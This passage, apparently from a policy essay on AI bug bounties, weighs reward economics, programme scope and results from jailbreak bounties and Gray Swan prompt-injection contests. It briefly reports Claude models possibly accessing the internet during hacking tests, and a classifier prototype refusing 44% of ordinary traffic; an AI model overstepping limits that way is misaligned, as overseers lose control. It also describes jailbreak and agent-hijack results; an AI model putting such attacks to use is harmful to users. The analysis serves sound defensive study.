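Even so, *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* finds that companies tend to pay too little. Everyone gets the same reward, so raising it to win over a dangerous attacker also means paying more to people who were never a threat. The paper gives the example of Uber, which once paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, when its public bounty paid at most $10,000. A company can limit the problem by paying different amounts for different work. Apple has offered no more than half the maximum reward for a basic demonstration without a working exploit, and OpenAI now multiplies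 its base reward for high-quality reports.

The two models differ on how many testers a builder should want. Gal-Or and colleagues calculate that a private programme facing five attackers should invite only two or three experts, because each extra rival lowers the others' chance of winning and so discourages them. In *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, extra cooperative testers always improve security, even when their rewards cost the company more than it saves. A builder watching its budget might therefore stop recruiting before its users would want it to.

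Safe harbour creates a similar conflict. Testers want it broad, but the company often can't tell from its logs who is testing and who is preparing an attack. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* shows that a loosely written safe harbour promise can lower the company's payoff by letting attackers pass as testers. It recommends making testers identify their traffic, as Anthropic does with its HackerOne email addresses.

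The paper is fairly reassuring about whether builders test less. The company does cut back its own search, because outsiders do some of the work and it now loses less, on average, when someone else finds a flaw first. Some attackers may then search harder because they face less competition from the company, but the overall chance that someone misuses the flaw still falls. The company keeps searching partly because it doesn't have to pay a reward for flaws it finds itself.

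That conclusion rests on the generous assumptions that the company bears the full loss from an attack and fixes every flaw immediately and at no cost. If other people bore much of the loss, the company would have less reason to keep looking for flaws. The model also has no release date, so the company in it can't use the extra security to justify launching sooner. Some evidence suggests that in-house effort does fall in practice. Zhou and Hui (2022), which Gal-Or and colleagues cite, found that in-house contributors reported fewer bugs and did less of their other work after the Internet Bug Bounty began.

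### How well the models fit AI

The race matters only if testers and attackers look for the same flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite research suggesting that they often don't, at least over short periods, and that the flaws attackers exploit differ systematically from those testers report. Suppose testers look for only half of the flaws that attackers seek. Doubling the testers' effort then cuts the attackers' share of all those flaws from 67% to 60%, half the improvement in the original example.

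*On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021), a study of the bounty for Google's Chromium browser project, points out that outsiders add little if they find the same flaws as the builder's own staff. A builder therefore wants testers who think like its attackers rather than its employees. A bounty's scope can easily undermine this, because testers look for the flaws that earn rewards. People who want to misuse OpenAI's models still have reason to look for jailbreaks, even though its public safety bounty excludes them.

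The attacker's gain is another weak point in the formula for the best reward because, as Oyama and colleagues observe, a company's records don't contain it. In their main example they set it at about three times the tester's total reward, so attackers win most races, although attackers exploit only a few percent of the flaws that become public. Estimates for a single flaw can also be rough. Bynario's chief executive put the black-market value of the Mac flaw it couldn't report at $100,000 to $200,000, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. With equal effort costs, moving from the bottom of that range to the top would raise the recommended reward by $50,000, which is more than OpenAI's usual maximum for a critical flaw. Some jailbreaks may have no market price to estimate, because the person using one wants instructions for a weapon and doesn't plan to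 sell anything.

Jailbreaks also fit poorly with the idea that the first finder takes everything. Many people can copy a jailbreak before the builder notices, and the builder's response may only make it work less often. Finding one first is therefore worth less to the testers' side, because attackers who come second can still benefit from it.

AI builders also don't set their release date and bounty together, although the race model assumes they do. ChatGPT had been public for more than four months when OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Launch Timing of Bug Bounty Programs for Software*, show that such a delay can be deliberate, because a company that sells subscriptions may do best to open its bounty after release if failures aren't too costly and the bounty greatly increases users' trust. A builder may still plan its release around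 a bounty it expects to open later, but the two decisions are less closely linked than the model assumes.

Competition could push the result in either direction. The race model has only one builder, although its cost of delay can include ground lost to competitors. Gal-Or and colleagues think an earlier release is most likely where delay is very expensive, as it seems to be in the AI industry. But if a builder already releases each model as soon as it can to keep up with rivals, there is little testing time left for a bounty to displace, so the bounty would barely change the release date.

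AI models also differ from most software because attackers can use a new model as a tool as well as attack it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) studies a different release game, in which public release starts a race that strengthens both attackers and defenders but puts neither ahead. Only a temporary gap in capability protects people in that game, because raising both sides to the same higher level doesn't help. The capability figures come from a panel of language models judging benchmark evidence, so the exact results deserve some caution. Still, if the game is roughly right, a builder's release date affects how well attackers can search everyone else's products for flaws, and a bounty on the builder's own product doesn't make the builder pay for that effect.

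No direct evidence has turned up that a bounty changed the release date of any AI model. Gal-Or and colleagues derive their result from theory and don't test it on release records. OpenAI's decision to set aside bonus money for testing newly launched features is equally consistent with moving testing to after launch and with adding an extra check. The closest case in ordinary software is more hopeful. Sims reports that a surge in flaws found and fixed in Google's Chrome browser led the company to speed up its releases. Those releases carry fixes to users, so speeding them up can shorten the time users are exposed.

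## What counts as a flaw worth paying for

When a tester opens a stranger's files through a hole in a website, the builder can repeat the steps and see the same files. Both can agree that it is a flaw, so they only have to settle the price. When a tester reports a problem with a model's behaviour, the two often disagree about whether it is a flaw worth paying for at all.

The dispute over Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, which led to the model's suspension in June 2026, shows how much informed people can disagree. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. Anthropic considered the jailbreak a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who read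 the Amazon report, went further. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had asked what any normal defender would ask, and that this was exactly what the model was for.

### Security flaws, safety failures and policy breaches

If a company's chatbot shows one customer another customer's emails, that is a security flaw, because someone has gained access or control they shouldn't have. If it explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen, that is a safety failure, because someone may now be able to do serious harm, even though nobody has broken into anything. If it swears at a customer, that is only a policy breach, because it has broken the builder's rules and done little else.

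OpenAI (2025) separates security from safety when it decides which flaws get a CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Only technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data qualify. Reports of jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) go through other channels.

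Telling a safety failure from a policy breach requires judging the consequences. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily attackers could learn it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools rates 0 without further scoring.

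Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, even though the model's behaviour is the same, because every scanner now detects the flaw. A tester therefore can't work out a jailbreak's value from the model alone, and that value can drop when a competitor releases a better tool.

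### How the main programmes draw the line

Builders revise their rules often. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's jailbreak programme both use terms from March 2026. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological risks into a permanent private programme. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises Google's terms in 2026. The evidence on Meta is older and comes from a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

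| Programme | What the builder pays for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Outside text that hijacks a user's agent, other materially harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways around account bans | Jailbreaks in general |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty (by application) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a fixed biological challenge | Other kinds of flaw |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty (by application) | Universal jailbreaks that get detailed answers to a fixed set of biological questions | Narrow jailbreaks and ordinary software bugs |
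| Google | Harmful actions by AI systems, leaks of users' data, theft of model parameters, manipulation of another user's AI | Jailbreaks and hallucinations |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, such as extraction of training data | Flaws outside privacy and security |

Microsoft also pays for AI flaws and grades them on a separate severity table, according to Piao and colleagues. One attack in the table is an input that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output", a demanding standard for systems whose answers vary from one try to the next. The Future of Life Institute found no bounty for universal jailbreaks at xAI or at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, though these companies may have changed their rules since July 2025.

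A fixed set of questions helps buyer and seller recognise the same flaw, but AI developers differ on what a universal jailbreak has to do. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* required a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten biological and chemical questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. For GPT-5.5 there were five questions, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. The testers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* were given eight questions.

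Anthropic shares its questions with accepted testers but grades the results at its sole discretion against an internal rubric, so testers don't know exactly how their answers will be marked. The questions are all about biology. For hacking, Anthropic opened a separate HackerOne channel where people can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, but it announced no reward for them.

### What 264 companies accept

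A 2025 study by Piao and colleagues, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, provides the broadest evidence on scope. The researchers took 264 companies from product lists by the market analyst Gartner and found 168 disclosure documents. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws, and the researchers classified what those companies accepted or refused. To check the classification, two researchers independently coded 100 passages and largely agreed. The study also traced changes in the rules from 2018 to August 2025.

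Companies were most consistent about familiar security failures. Nine policies accepted unauthorised access to data and none excluded it. Nine also accepted model extraction, which means stealing a model or its workings, and one refused it. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies accept model extraction because their own intellectual property is at risk. Prompt injection was also mostly in scope, with ten policies accepting it and four excluding it. But only three policies accepted jailbreaks, while eight excluded them, and only one accepted hallucinations, while six excluded them. Companies were almost evenly split on harmful or insecure output, which ten accepted and twelve refused. These acceptance rates vary widely, but each is based on only a handful of companies.

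The researchers sorted the full sample into 46 companies that clarified their position on AI flaws, 115 that had rules or a contact address but didn't mention AI, and 103 that excluded AI flaws or had no reporting channel. Companies with no rule on AI flaws may still fix them, as the maker of the code editor Cursor did when a prompt injection let an attacker run code through its agent. The classification is also partly out of date. OpenAI was among the companies that accepted reports about model behaviour through a side channel without paying for them, but it has since opened its Safety Bug Bounty.

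Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 publicly reported AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage, and journalists can easily see an offensive answer but may never hear of a data leak that a company fixes quietly. The count also doesn't measure how much harm each incident did.

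### Hard cases

If a jailbreak works once in 1,000 tries, an attacker who automates 10,000 tries can expect about 10 successes, and one may be enough if the answer helps to make a weapon. But a builder that repeats the tester's steps 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no success, so it usually can't tell an honest report from a false one. To have a 95% chance of seeing the jailbreak work at least once, the builder would have to try about 3,000 times. An attack that works half the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, which is a decent practical reason for OpenAI's rule that an agent hijack must work at least half the time.

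*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls that threshold far too high. It also quotes a less strict rule from OpenAI, which accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" with high impact if the tester can show the result is not "a one-off fluke". A hijack that works once in 1,000 tries might earn a reward, but a tester can't be sure which standard OpenAI will apply. An ordinary jailbreak earns nothing in the public programme, even if it works every time.

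In a private programme, what counts as a flaw worth paying for depends on whether testers can retry. If they can retry each of eight questions separately, a method that works once in 1,000 tries needs about 8,000 tries on average to get all eight answered. If all eight must be answered in a single pass, and each succeeds independently, the chance of success is one in a trillion trillion.

Attacks that rarely succeed may matter most when the aim is to hijack someone's agent. A builder that monitors use has many chances to detect someone who makes thousands of dangerous requests from one account, but an attacker who sends a malicious email to 10,000 people makes only one attempt on each person's agent.

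Some flaws affect many builders' models at once. The CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates vulnerability reports, warned in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) of two methods that defeated safeguards across several AI services. Under its security bounty, Anthropic promises never to stop testers from reporting a shared flaw to other companies. Participants in its jailbreak programme, however, agree not to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent. Taken literally, this means a tester who finds that the same jailbreak works on Google's model needs Anthropic's permission to warn Google.

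Flaws shared by several models are also hard to grade. Anthropic judged the Fable 5 jailbreak to be minor partly because other models could produce the same results. That seems right if those models produce the results without a jailbreak. But if every model needs a jailbreak to produce them, each developer could call the flaw minor because other models share it, and nobody would treat it as serious.

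A similar problem arises with harmful text available elsewhere. OpenAI won't pay for a jailbreak that returns information people can easily find with a search engine. This is usually sensible, since blocking the answer in ChatGPT wouldn't stop anyone from looking it up. But a model can also tell a beginner which of a dozen methods works and correct their mistakes. Anthropic's draft scale lowers the score when a user needs expertise to tell good outputs from bad ones. By the same reasoning, a model that supplies that expertise adds something a search engine doesn't, even if every fact is public.

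An agent can also misbehave when nobody is attacking it. On 23 July 2026 Anthropic began reviewing transcripts from tests of its models' hacking abilities. It stopped all such tests the same day, after finding cases where Claude may have accessed the internet. The incidents involved three models and dated back to April. Outside testers had little chance of catching them, because the tests ran on Anthropic's dedicated infrastructure.

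For released products, OpenAI leaves some room for such cases. It will consider any potentially harmful action by one of its agents if the tester can show plausible and material harm. Anthropic excludes some behaviour that the user has allowed. For example, one mode lets its coding agent, Claude Code, change any file in its working folder, and other software may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who turned on that mode responsible. Accidents are also a poor fit for a bounty because the person who sees one is often an ordinary user who wasn't looking for it, kept no record and can't reproduce it.

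### Why builders keep the scope narrow

Of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied, only two gave the lack of a discrete fix as a reason for excluding AI flaws, though it is the best-known reason for excluding jailbreaks. Eight cited a lack of demonstrated impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five cited problems they couldn't reproduce, and four cited low risk. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The jailbreak itself does stay within the session, but the user may go on to harm other people.

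The worry about endless reports is more convincing. An attacker can reword a jailbreak indefinitely, so a builder that paid for every successful prompt could pay thousands of times for one weakness. Anthropic's security bounty has a similar problem with ways around Claude Code's permission prompt. Anthropic warns testers that it will probably close new reports of these bypasses as duplicates while it works on a broader fix.

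A fix can also remove something useful. According to a defence of Fable 5 quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Amazon's prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and a builder can't remove the model's ability to answer such requests without making it worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

Critics reply that the excluded flaws may be the most harmful ones. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that if a careful builder's model causes serious harm, internal testing will probably have missed the cause. It recommends that builders pay for almost any flaw that could do substantial harm and isn't simply the user's mistake, including jailbreaks that reveal dangerous information. Even without a fix, a builder could use a report of the flaw to decide whether to pause deployment.

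Anthropic's draft scale supports the critics on one point, because it allows the company to raise a jailbreak's severity when there is no near-term fix. But OpenAI considers flaws outside its listed categories only if they come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The lack of a fix could therefore make a flaw both more dangerous and less likely to earn a reward.

Builders have partly accepted the critics' argument by paying, in private programmes, for universal jailbreaks that get dangerous biological information from a model. The argument looks strongest for equally broad jailbreaks in other dangerous fields, such as hacking. It is much weaker for hallucinations, because testers could keep finding false answers for as long as a builder kept paying.

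### What testers may not publish

Testers in Anthropic's jailbreak programme can say that it exists and that they take part. Without permission, they can't reveal the questions, the models they tested, details of the safeguards, the names of other participants or any jailbreak, fixed or not. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for its GPT-5 programme covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, and its current biological programme also requires one.

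The terms for ordinary security flaws are looser. OpenAI works out a publication date with the tester once a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place. Many of these flaws may still never enter the public CVE catalogue, because OpenAI generally gives CVE numbers only to flaws in software it distributes, not to flaws on its own servers.

Builders have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A jailbreak may still work occasionally after a fix, or it may work on a competitor's model. If the questions leaked, a builder might also have to replace them, which would make it harder to compare one model with the next.

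But secrecy also hides information that customers could use. Unless the builders publish the results, a hospital choosing between two models for a patient helpline can't learn how many universal jailbreaks testers found in each, how long the search took or whether old methods work again on a new version. Testers deciding where to spend their time also can't see which earlier reports a builder rejected and why. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* recommends publishing real examples of accepted and rejected reports, without the details that would help attackers.

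For reports it sends from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws in other people's software after 30 days instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It reasons that a bug one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it no longer expects a report to stay private for months. Attackers may rediscover jailbreaks in the same way. But people can often protect themselves from a software bug by installing a patch, whereas publishing a jailbreak that nobody can fully fix mostly helps those who want to use it. That is a good reason to keep the method secret, but a much weaker reason to hide how many jailbreaks testers found or how long each one kept working.

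## What paid attackers have found

The case for a market depends on outsiders finding flaws that builders miss. AI builders have tested this by offering money to thousands of people, with very uneven results. Entrants broke every model in two large contests, but OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had paid for only six findings by mid-2026.

### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to block material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested a prototype through a private bounty on HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants. About 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. They had two months to find a single method that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten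 forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the method worked on.

No tester got answers to all ten questions. Only nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six, even when the researchers counted answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's. When they required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. Anthropic paid a total of $95,000. From usage logs and a survey of testers, Sharma and colleagues estimated that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is presumably why Anthropic says "over 3,000 hours".

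One report did seem to answer everything. The cause was a bug in the software around the classifier. It let through up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after the classifier had flagged an answer. Outsiders had found an ordinary software bug that the builder had missed, but not a weakness in the classifier itself.

Many of the best-scoring reports came from testers who exploited the marking scheme. They asked milder versions of the questions, or got very long answers that earned marks by including a lot of material. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have helped a weapon-maker much less than their scores suggest.

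The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it far too strict to release. A system that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test, so the prototype's success is weak evidence that a usable product would resist jailbreaks.

Anthropic then let the public try, from 3 to 10 February 2025, to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By then it had a revised set of classifiers for that subject, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic doesn't specify in its account of the challenge which version it put online, but it presents the exercise as preparation for real use. The prototype refused too often for that, so Anthropic probably used the revised version.

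Of the 13,960 people who tried the challenge, Anthropic counted only the 339 who got past at least one question. Those 339 spent about 3,700 hours on it and sent more than 300,000 messages. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but three individuals and a team of two did in the last two. Anthropic judged the team's method to be a universal jailbreak and another method to be borderline. It had offered $10,000 to the first to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

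The public had some advantages over the earlier testers. An automated grader told them immediately whether an answer passed, and they could keep trying, while testers of the prototype mostly got one retry. Real attackers face a harder task than either group, because they can learn whether the instructions work only by following them. Anthropic also didn't change the classifiers during the week. In a real product, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers and update its defences.

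### What later versions showed

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) opened another private bounty, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later that month it moved the testers to Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports what paid testers found in four successive designs. The paper calls a jailbreak high-risk if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

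| Classifier design | Model guarded | Testers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One check on the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None |
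| Production version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None |

Testing of the oldest design revealed attacks that worked because neither classifier had access to the question and the answer together, so Anthropic built one that processes both at once.

The falling rate is encouraging, but it is based on very few jailbreaks. If the production version were no better than the oldest design, testers would have found 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 queries, but one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards along the way, so the versions didn't all face the same test.

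The third row of the table needs a larger correction. Paid testers sent 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreak, but other outside experts who weren't part of the bounty found some in the same system. They needed substantial effort and automated tools.

A successful jailbreak may leave the attacker with a less capable model. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks. Some jailbreaks are therefore less dangerous than they look, though the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

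### What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is

*P*(none) = *e*^(−*λT*)

If the rate is one jailbreak per 1,000 hours, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is *e*^(−3), or about 5%. A higher rate would make that chance smaller, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. For any search that finds none, the bound is about three divided by the number of hours.

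With the central estimate of 4,720 hours, the bound for Anthropic's prototype falls to 0.64 per 1,000 hours. The production version went 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak, so its bound is 1.7 per 1,000 hours. This newer system may well be stronger, but its bound is higher because the search was shorter.

The true rate could be far below the bound, or zero. But if it were at the bound, a second search as long as the first would have a 95% chance of breaking the system. The bound is therefore a weak guarantee, because attackers can copy a single successful attack.

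The February challenge produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, or 0.27 per 1,000 hours, which is well below the prototype's bound. A system with that rate would have a 44% chance of getting through a 3,000-hour test unbroken, so the two results could have come from equally strong systems. Counting all four winners raises the rate to 1.1 per 1,000 hours and lowers the chance of getting through 3,000 hours to 4%. By that measure the challenge was easier, though the cause could be the looser classifiers, the instant grading or the shorter list of questions.

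The calculation also assumes that every hour of searching is equally likely to succeed, which February's results make doubtful. If entrants spread their effort evenly over the week, they spent about 2,640 hours in the first five days, and nobody passed all eight questions. If Anthropic had stopped there, the upper bound would have been 1.1 successes per 1,000 hours. In the remaining 1,060 hours or so, entrants succeeded at a rate of 3.8 per 1,000 hours. They had probably learned from their failures, and the prizes, announced on the third day, may have attracted better entrants or made people try harder.

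The bound also applies only to attackers who resemble the testers. The experts who broke the two-stage design didn't, and neither would a government that funded such attacks. A bounty's rules affect whom it attracts and when they stop. Testers of the prototype could collect their money with half-detailed answers, so they had little reason to keep looking for more serious flaws.

Finally, the bound applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Franco's experiment suggests that an update can make a model much easier to persuade, so thousands of hours of unsuccessful attacks on Claude Fable 5 would have provided very little evidence about the security of Fable 5.1.

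### Contests in the Arena

In Gray Swan's Arena, entrants try to make a simulated AI agent take a forbidden action. In one scenario, they try to get another patient's medical records from a clinic's agent. Each success is called a break. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out the rules of a contest sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models were anonymous, new scenarios appeared every week, and entrants had to write their attacks by hand. An AI judge ruled on each attempt immediately, and entrants who disagreed could appeal to experts from the UK institute and its American counterpart.

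The organisers set aside half of the $171,800 for the people with the most breaks, $45,000 to share among all the breaks, $25,800 for people who were first to break a given model in every scenario of a round, and $5,000 for newcomers. The last $10,000 was for examples of models refusing harmless requests, a sensible addition because Anthropic's prototype had withstood its testers partly by refusing so many requests.

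*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 entrants made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models in 44 scenarios between 8 March and 6 April 2025. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every target behaviour. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks that entrants typed directly to the agent.

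The researchers then chose 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. Most of the models broke their rules in nearly all the scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts per scenario. The entrants had therefore found weaknesses that also existed in other models, including newer ones.

A later contest focused on indirect prompt injection. Entrants had to make the agent do something harmful and also leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user, which made the task harder. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts and in 13 of 37 scenarios, compared with 8.5% of attempts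 and all 37 scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant.

The number of breaks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the contest, even for the strongest models. This suggests that entrants were not running out of ways to break the models, although some of the later breaks reused earlier tricks.

These rates are much higher than an attacker should expect against a real product. Entrants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action to trigger. Gray Swan also asked builders to turn off the filters that usually surround a model. The contest therefore shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in models, but not how many of their attacks the full products would have stopped.

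Gray Swan's biggest contest so far began in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI are providing $300,000 in prizes, and that new scenarios for hijacking agents are released each week until 2 November. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the contest among the outside tests of its Beam model before release. Overall results do not appear to have been published. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models have become substantially more robust since 2024, when skilled entrants could usually jailbreak even the best models within about a day. He also said attacking agents takes more technical skill, so fewer people can do it.

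Some of what entrants find now also reaches the public through a free tracker, which Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. The tracker compares models on 17 benchmarks, including one for indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan uses the Arena to identify new attacks for its benchmarks.

### Fewer flaws than breaks

The 8,648 breaks in the indirect injection contest came from fewer than 8,648 separate flaws. Dziemian and colleagues removed an attack only if it was an exact copy of another on the same model and scenario. They found one group of 63 nearly identical attacks from a single entrant that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Fixing the underlying weakness might have stopped all of them.

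Automated attack tools inflate their totals in the same way. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one tool produced 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another produced 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with new methods. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. The researchers think the larger collection was mostly the same few tricks reworded. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried.

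Breaks also differ in value. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A prize that pays the same for every break encourages people to collect easy ones, even though a single break of the strongest model may expose a weakness in all the others.

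Builders don't necessarily learn about these shared weaknesses. Gray Swan gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights, and gave the full set only to the British and American government institutes. A lab therefore didn't receive the attacks on competitors' private models, even though many of them might have worked on its own models too.

### Would the builders have found them anyway?

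None of these programmes published how many outside findings the builder had already recorded, which would be the most direct test of the premise. The next best evidence comes from people and machines attacking the same target.

OpenAI trains an internal model, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI rebuilt the indirect injection contest and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios it hadn't trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers succeeded in only a small share.

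An early version of GPT-Red also found a kind of attack that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. A strategy with the same name had the highest success rate in the human contest. OpenAI staff helped write the paper on that contest, so the two discoveries may not be independent. Still, OpenAI's own tool can apparently find at least some of the attacks that outsiders find.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, while the contest's entrants divided their time among 13 models for a share of $40,000. GPT-Red's higher score also doesn't mean that it found everything the humans did. Premise 1 could still hold if people find a few important weaknesses that the machine overlooks, but the published results count successes and don't measure how much the humans' findings overlap with GPT-Red's.

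*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also put humans at a disadvantage when comparing them with automated attacks. In its contest, people attacked ten models and five defences. They had to make an agent carry out the attacker's task and also finish the user's, while the automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's task. The organisers also paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so some people were trying to shorten their attacks. A lower human success rate under those rules wouldn't show that the automated attacks were better at finding flaws.

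Human findings can also improve automated attackers and defences. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan uses Arena data to train Shade, its automated attacker, and Cygnal, a filter that it sells. Gray Swan told entrants in the 2025 challenge that it didn't train its defences on their attacks, so its policy has either changed or differs between contests.

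### Six findings at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty looks very different from the contests. By mid-2026, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, it had paid for six findings, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. No newer count has turned up. The essay dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it only in March 2026, so most testers may have had just a few months to take part. Even so, OpenAI's first security bounty accepted 50 flaws in about two months.

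The essay's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. This is hard to accept for the models alone, because GPT-Red broke nearly every one it attacked, up to and including GPT-5.5. It also achieved all three of its goals against a live AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office, including cancelling another customer's order. But Andon Labs built that agent, and OpenAI's own products may have better protection. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol also resists GPT-Red much better.

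The rules probably explain more. They exclude ordinary jailbreaks and require a hijack to work at least half the time. A fair number of attacks might have met the second requirement, since at least half worked again when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models. The need to show material harm in a real product is probably a bigger obstacle. Arena entrants are given a target and a place to attack it, while bounty testers have to find both.

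Testers may also have stayed away because they could earn more elsewhere. Someone who can hijack a well-defended agent could enter a contest with $300,000 in prizes, or apply for OpenAI's private biology bounty, which offered $25,000, instead of working for a programme whose recent payments averaged $250.

Narrow rules and low participation therefore seem a more likely explanation than robust systems, but the published figures aren't enough to be sure. OpenAI would need to publish how many people searched, for how long, and why it rejected the reports it didn't pay for. Six findings would be fairly good news after 100,000 hours of searching, but would suggest a product with many flaws after only 100.

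## What larger rewards buy

The second premise of the argument for a market is that payment leads outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty received six valid findings and usually paid no more than $250 for each. Higher rewards might have drawn more. Researchers have measured how testers respond to higher rewards for ordinary software flaws, but I have found no comparable measurement for jailbreaks.

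### Google's natural experiment

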